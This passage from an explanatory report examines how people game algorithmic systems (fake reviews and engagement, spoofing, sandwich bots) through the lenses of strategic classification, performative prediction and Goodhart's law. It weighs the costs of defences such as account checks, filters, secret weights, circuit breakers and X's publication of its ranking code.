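To set the best bar, the shop has to know what cheating costs. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost has a simple form, such as the price of the extra books. They also proved that, for costs in general, even coming close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) covers the case where the operator doesn't know the costs. The operator announces a rule, watches how people respond and adjusts the rule in the next round.

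### Why retraining may not end it

A model that keeps training on recent data can learn to ignore the signals that sellers fake, but the sellers then change their behaviour, which changes the next batch of data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction.

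Imagine a shop whose model has a single number, its trust in reviews. Each retraining sets this number to the share of recent reviews that inspectors found to be genuine. The more the model trusts reviews, the more fakes sellers buy:

genuine share = 1 − s × trust

Here *s* measures how strongly sellers react. If *s* is 0.5 and trust starts at 1, half the next reviews are genuine, so trust falls to 0.5. Sellers then buy fewer fakes, so trust rises to 0.75. It next falls to 0.625 and settles at about 0.67. If *s* is 1, every review is fake when trust is 1, so trust falls to 0. Sellers then stop buying fakes, trust returns to 1, and the cycle repeats.

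Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if

ε < γ / β

where ε is how much the data can shift when the model changes, γ is how sharply the model's error curves upwards around its best setting, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the error can change. In the shop example, ε equals *s*. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles whenever *s* is below 1. If any of the theorem's conditions fails, there is no guarantee, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, points out. Large neural networks generally don't meet the condition on γ, so the theorem can't promise that a real feed will settle.

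Gaming may continue even after retraining settles. At a trust of 0.67, a third of the shop's reviews are still fake, and further retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under their conditions, the settled model is close to the best one available if it influences the data only weakly. When that influence is stronger, the settled model can be much worse than the best one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which retraining settles on the worst possible model.

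Retraining settles in more cases if it also uses data from earlier rounds, as Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*. If the shop with *s* = 1 averages the genuine shares from the last two rounds, its trust stops alternating between 0 and 1 and approaches 0.5, at which point half the reviews are fake.

### Goodhart's law

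These results give a precise form to Goodhart's law, often put as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four ways this can happen, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant. In the adversarial form, people game the measure on purpose. But a measure can also fail without an adversary, because it was never the same thing as the goal. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study which found that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

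El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that pursuing a measure too far can be either useless or harmful, depending on how common extreme errors are. Suppose a shop promotes the best-rated of 1,000 products. If no rating is wrong by more than a tenth of a star, the promoted product is almost certainly good, but if a few sellers can buy two extra stars, it is probably one of theirs. Limiting how much any one group of accounts can change a score may therefore help even if it doesn't identify the cheaters.

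### What each defence changes

Defences differ in what they do to a manipulator's costs and gains, and in who has to pay for them.

| Defence | Main effect | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and account costs | False signals become more expensive | New users and people who need anonymity |
| Filtering and removal | False signals work for less time | Users whose genuine activity the filter removes |
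| Secret or random ranking weights | Manipulators need more trials to find what works | Outside researchers and honest users |
| Robust training | Easily faked signals count for less | Users who get less accurate predictions |
| Order surveillance | Manipulators are more likely to face penalties | Exchanges and traders under mistaken suspicion |
| Circuit breakers and price limits | A false price does less damage | Traders who need to trade during a pause |
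| Human approval of large trades | One bad decision loses less money | Firms that trade more slowly |

### Accounts, filters and ranking weights

Fake account prices vary by platform. In the NATO centre's latest test, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found average prices of about 0.8 euro cents on Instagram, 1.3 on X and 71.5 on VKontakte. At those prices, 400 accounts cost about €5 on X and €286 on VKontakte. The researchers see a high price partly as a sign that a platform makes accounts hard to create, although demand also affects prices.

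The researchers also tried to register accounts automatically. TikTok and YouTube let their program through without a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram typically required one, but paid services can solve it. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the automated accounts immediately. But Bluesky left up all the fake engagement the researchers had bought, so a barrier at registration does little against accounts that have already passed it. It also doesn't stop hijacked accounts, like those behind the fake trends in Turkey, or real customers who accept refunds for five-star reviews.

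Filters can catch some of what gets past registration, but they often act too late. Apple, for example, took up to six months to undo the effect of fake reviews in its App Store. Gu and colleagues point out that platforms have to weigh faster filtering against its expense and the inconvenience that detection errors cause users. Suppose 10% of a million reviews are fake, and a filter removes 90% of the fake reviews but also 5% of the genuine ones. It deletes 90,000 fake reviews and 45,000 genuine ones, so a third of the deleted reviews are genuine.

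User reports do little to reduce gaming. When the NATO researchers reported a sample of fake accounts, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days, and X removed only 2.5%. TikTok deleted the fake activity on the posts that the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on their other posts.

Platforms can also hide how their ranking works. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because information may leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results, as Larsen and Veiby did with Timber Hill's program. Secrecy is more useful when each test of the rule is expensive or the rule changes often.

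Randomising ranking weights can also make trials less informative. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, found an optional feature in X's 2025 code that multiplies each weight by 1 + *b*, where *b* is a random number between 0 and 1 that depends on the user and the day. It is off by default, and they do not say why X wrote it. If X turned it on, someone who bought replies would find it harder to measure their exact effect. But positive weights would stay positive, so a higher predicted chance of a reply would still raise a post's score.

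### Training a model to expect manipulation

A model can give more weight to signals that manipulators have more to lose by changing. Hardt and colleagues tested this on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change some features of a message, but removing a link to malware would defeat its purpose. A classifier that accounted for what spammers would lose by changing each feature was more accurate than a standard one, even when there was little gaming and the estimates of those losses were partly wrong. However, the researchers modelled how spammers would respond and did not observe real spammers adapting to the classifier.

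A defence can reduce accuracy on unaltered data, as it did when Nehemya and colleagues retrained their share-price models on altered examples. A trading firm might decide against such a defence if it expects few attacks. Hardt and colleagues found that a hybrid of their classifier and a standard one often achieved a good compromise between accuracy and resistance to gaming.

### Surveillance, pauses and human approval

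Order surveillance deters spoofing only if the expected punishment outweighs the profit. In his settlement with the CFTC, Coscia gave up his gains and paid a fine of the same size. A trader facing only that penalty would expect to profit from spoofing if the chance of being caught was below 50%. Sarao's fine was twice his gains, which lowers that threshold to about 33%. Prison sentences and trading bans strengthen deterrence, but slow enforcement weakens it. The authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the 2010 flash crash.

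Traders can adjust their orders to avoid triggering a fixed alarm. Suppose an exchange investigates anyone whose average order is more than five times the size of their average trade. The trader in the earlier example, with three decoy orders for 100 contracts and one real order for 5, has a ratio of about 15. If she splits the same 300 contracts into 12 decoy orders of 25, the ratio falls to about 4.7, too low to trigger an investigation. The exchange would do better to compare the total size of her cancelled orders with the total she traded, and to check which side of the market each was on.

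Circuit breakers pause trading after a sharp move, and price limits reject trades too far from a recent price. Neither has to identify a manipulator. The best evidence for them from May 2010 is that the E-mini began to recover soon after a five-second pause. But this is only one event, and the late price reports briefly stopped around the time the recovery began. The pause did not protect individual shares. A limit 10% below the earlier price would have stopped trades in Accenture below about $36, including those at one cent.

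These safeguards are too coarse to prevent most gaming. In the earlier spoofing example, the market maker's prices moved by 0.20 kroner, or 0.4%, on a share worth about 50 kroner. A limit tight enough to block that would also interrupt ordinary trading. Pauses can do harm too, because investors can't sell during them and some may rush to sell beforehand if they see one coming.

Human approval would help most against a large trade based on a single false report. Someone who spent five minutes checking the Associated Press tweet would probably have avoided selling at the bottom. Approval would have done little for Timber Hill, which lost its money in many small amounts, and Ethereum's 12-second blocks leave sandwich bots no time for human approval. A threshold on single trades is easy to get around. If a firm reviews purchases above $10,000, two false stories can each prompt an $8,000 purchase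 without triggering a review, so the threshold should apply to the total.

People do not always recognise a dangerous trade either. A person decided to start Waddell & Reed's selling program, and a second approval would have helped only if the reviewer had noticed how few buyers were left.

### Does publishing a ranking algorithm help manipulators?

X is the best case for comparing secrecy with transparency, because it has published more of its ranking code than most large platforms. It first released parts of the code in 2023. According to Bekavac and Mayer, it made only two substantial updates to that release, in July 2023 and September 2025, although Elon Musk had talked about updating the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. In January 2026, X started a separate, rewritten release.

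In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and let outsiders verify that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. On 13 August X published a much larger part of its code, including the weights it uses to rank posts. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026), an article for people who post online, lists some of them:

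| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying a link to the post | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |

*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the release, also states that a copied link has 40 times the weight of a like. The weights apply to predicted actions, so a bot cannot add 20 points to a post just by copying its link. Bots would first have to change a prediction. Raising the predicted chance of a copied link by one percentage point would raise the score by 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. To get the same increase through likes, bots would have to raise the predicted chance of a like by 40 percentage points.

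A manipulator can therefore see from the published weights which signal is most worth faking. Copying links may also suit manipulators because other users can't see who copied a link. Marketers quickly turned the release into advice. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained it to musicians and their promoters, and The Space Lab advised making posts that people will want to send to others. Such advice shows that people adapt to a published rule, but following the advice does not require fake accounts.

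X kept one part secret, the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it said bad actors could use them to evade the rules or create spam (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). There is a good case for treating these systems differently from the weights, because anyone with a copy of a spam detector could test thousands of messages privately until one passed. The weights mainly record what X has decided to reward, which its users have a reason to know.

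Published code has already revealed things that would have been hard to prove from outside. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 versions of X's code multiplied the scores of authors with a blue checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other users. Anyone could buy a checkmark, so a manipulator could pay X for a boost. In the 2025 version, those multipliers have been removed or no longer run, but the ranking model still uses the checkmark.

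Their audit also shows that publishing only part of a system can prove little. In the 2025 code they found 13 places where the running system depended on something X had left out, such as the ranking models and the working values of 30 weights. They also found 36 settings in old code that the feed no longer uses, which a less careful auditor might have mistaken for active features. The August 2026 release includes weights, which appears to fill one of the largest gaps, but Bekavac and Mayer did not examine the newer code.

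Before that release, outside researchers trained and ran X's scoring system, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). Their test shows that the published scoring code works, but not that the live feed runs the same code with the same settings. Outsiders would need access to X's production system or its logs to establish that.

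Secrecy probably hurts auditors more than it hurts well-funded manipulators, who can buy accounts and test what works. It offers more protection against small operators who can't afford many trials. Platforms could reduce the conflict between secrecy and auditing by giving full access only to approved researchers. The Digital Services Act already gives such researchers access to private data about risks, and Bekavac and Mayer argue that this could include source code.

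None of these sources measured whether manipulation increased after X published its weights. Researchers could find out by buying the same fake engagement before and after a future release and comparing how many real people saw the posts.

### How much does gaming still pay?

Some evidence counts against pessimism about defences. Between 2024 and 2025, fake accounts became more expensive on every platform the NATO researchers compared. The share of purchased engagement still online after four weeks fell from 83% in 2021 to 43% in 2025 on X, and from 92% to 56% on YouTube. Sellers' costs rise if they have to replace what the platforms delete.

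Less encouragingly, the same study found that a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers became cheaper on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte in 2025. Two of the companies selling fake engagement received about $265,000 and $124,000 over two years. These revenues are modest, but they show that customers kept buying. The researchers could fully trace only four of their own ten payments to such sellers, so they can't say how large the whole market is.

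Many schemes earn little, as James Craig's false tweets and the simulated attack on Amazon beauty products suggest. But Michael Smith's bots and the trap for JaredFromSubway each brought in millions of dollars. A few large successes may attract imitators even if most attempts lose money.

Operators adapt fastest when a weakness threatens their own business. Relay operators on Ethereum began installing a patch within hours of the April 2023 trap, presumably because traders would otherwise have stopped trusting them with their bundles. Twitter, by contrast, had not stopped the attacks on its Turkish trending list more than a year after acknowledging them. The fake trends misled its users but cost the company little directly.
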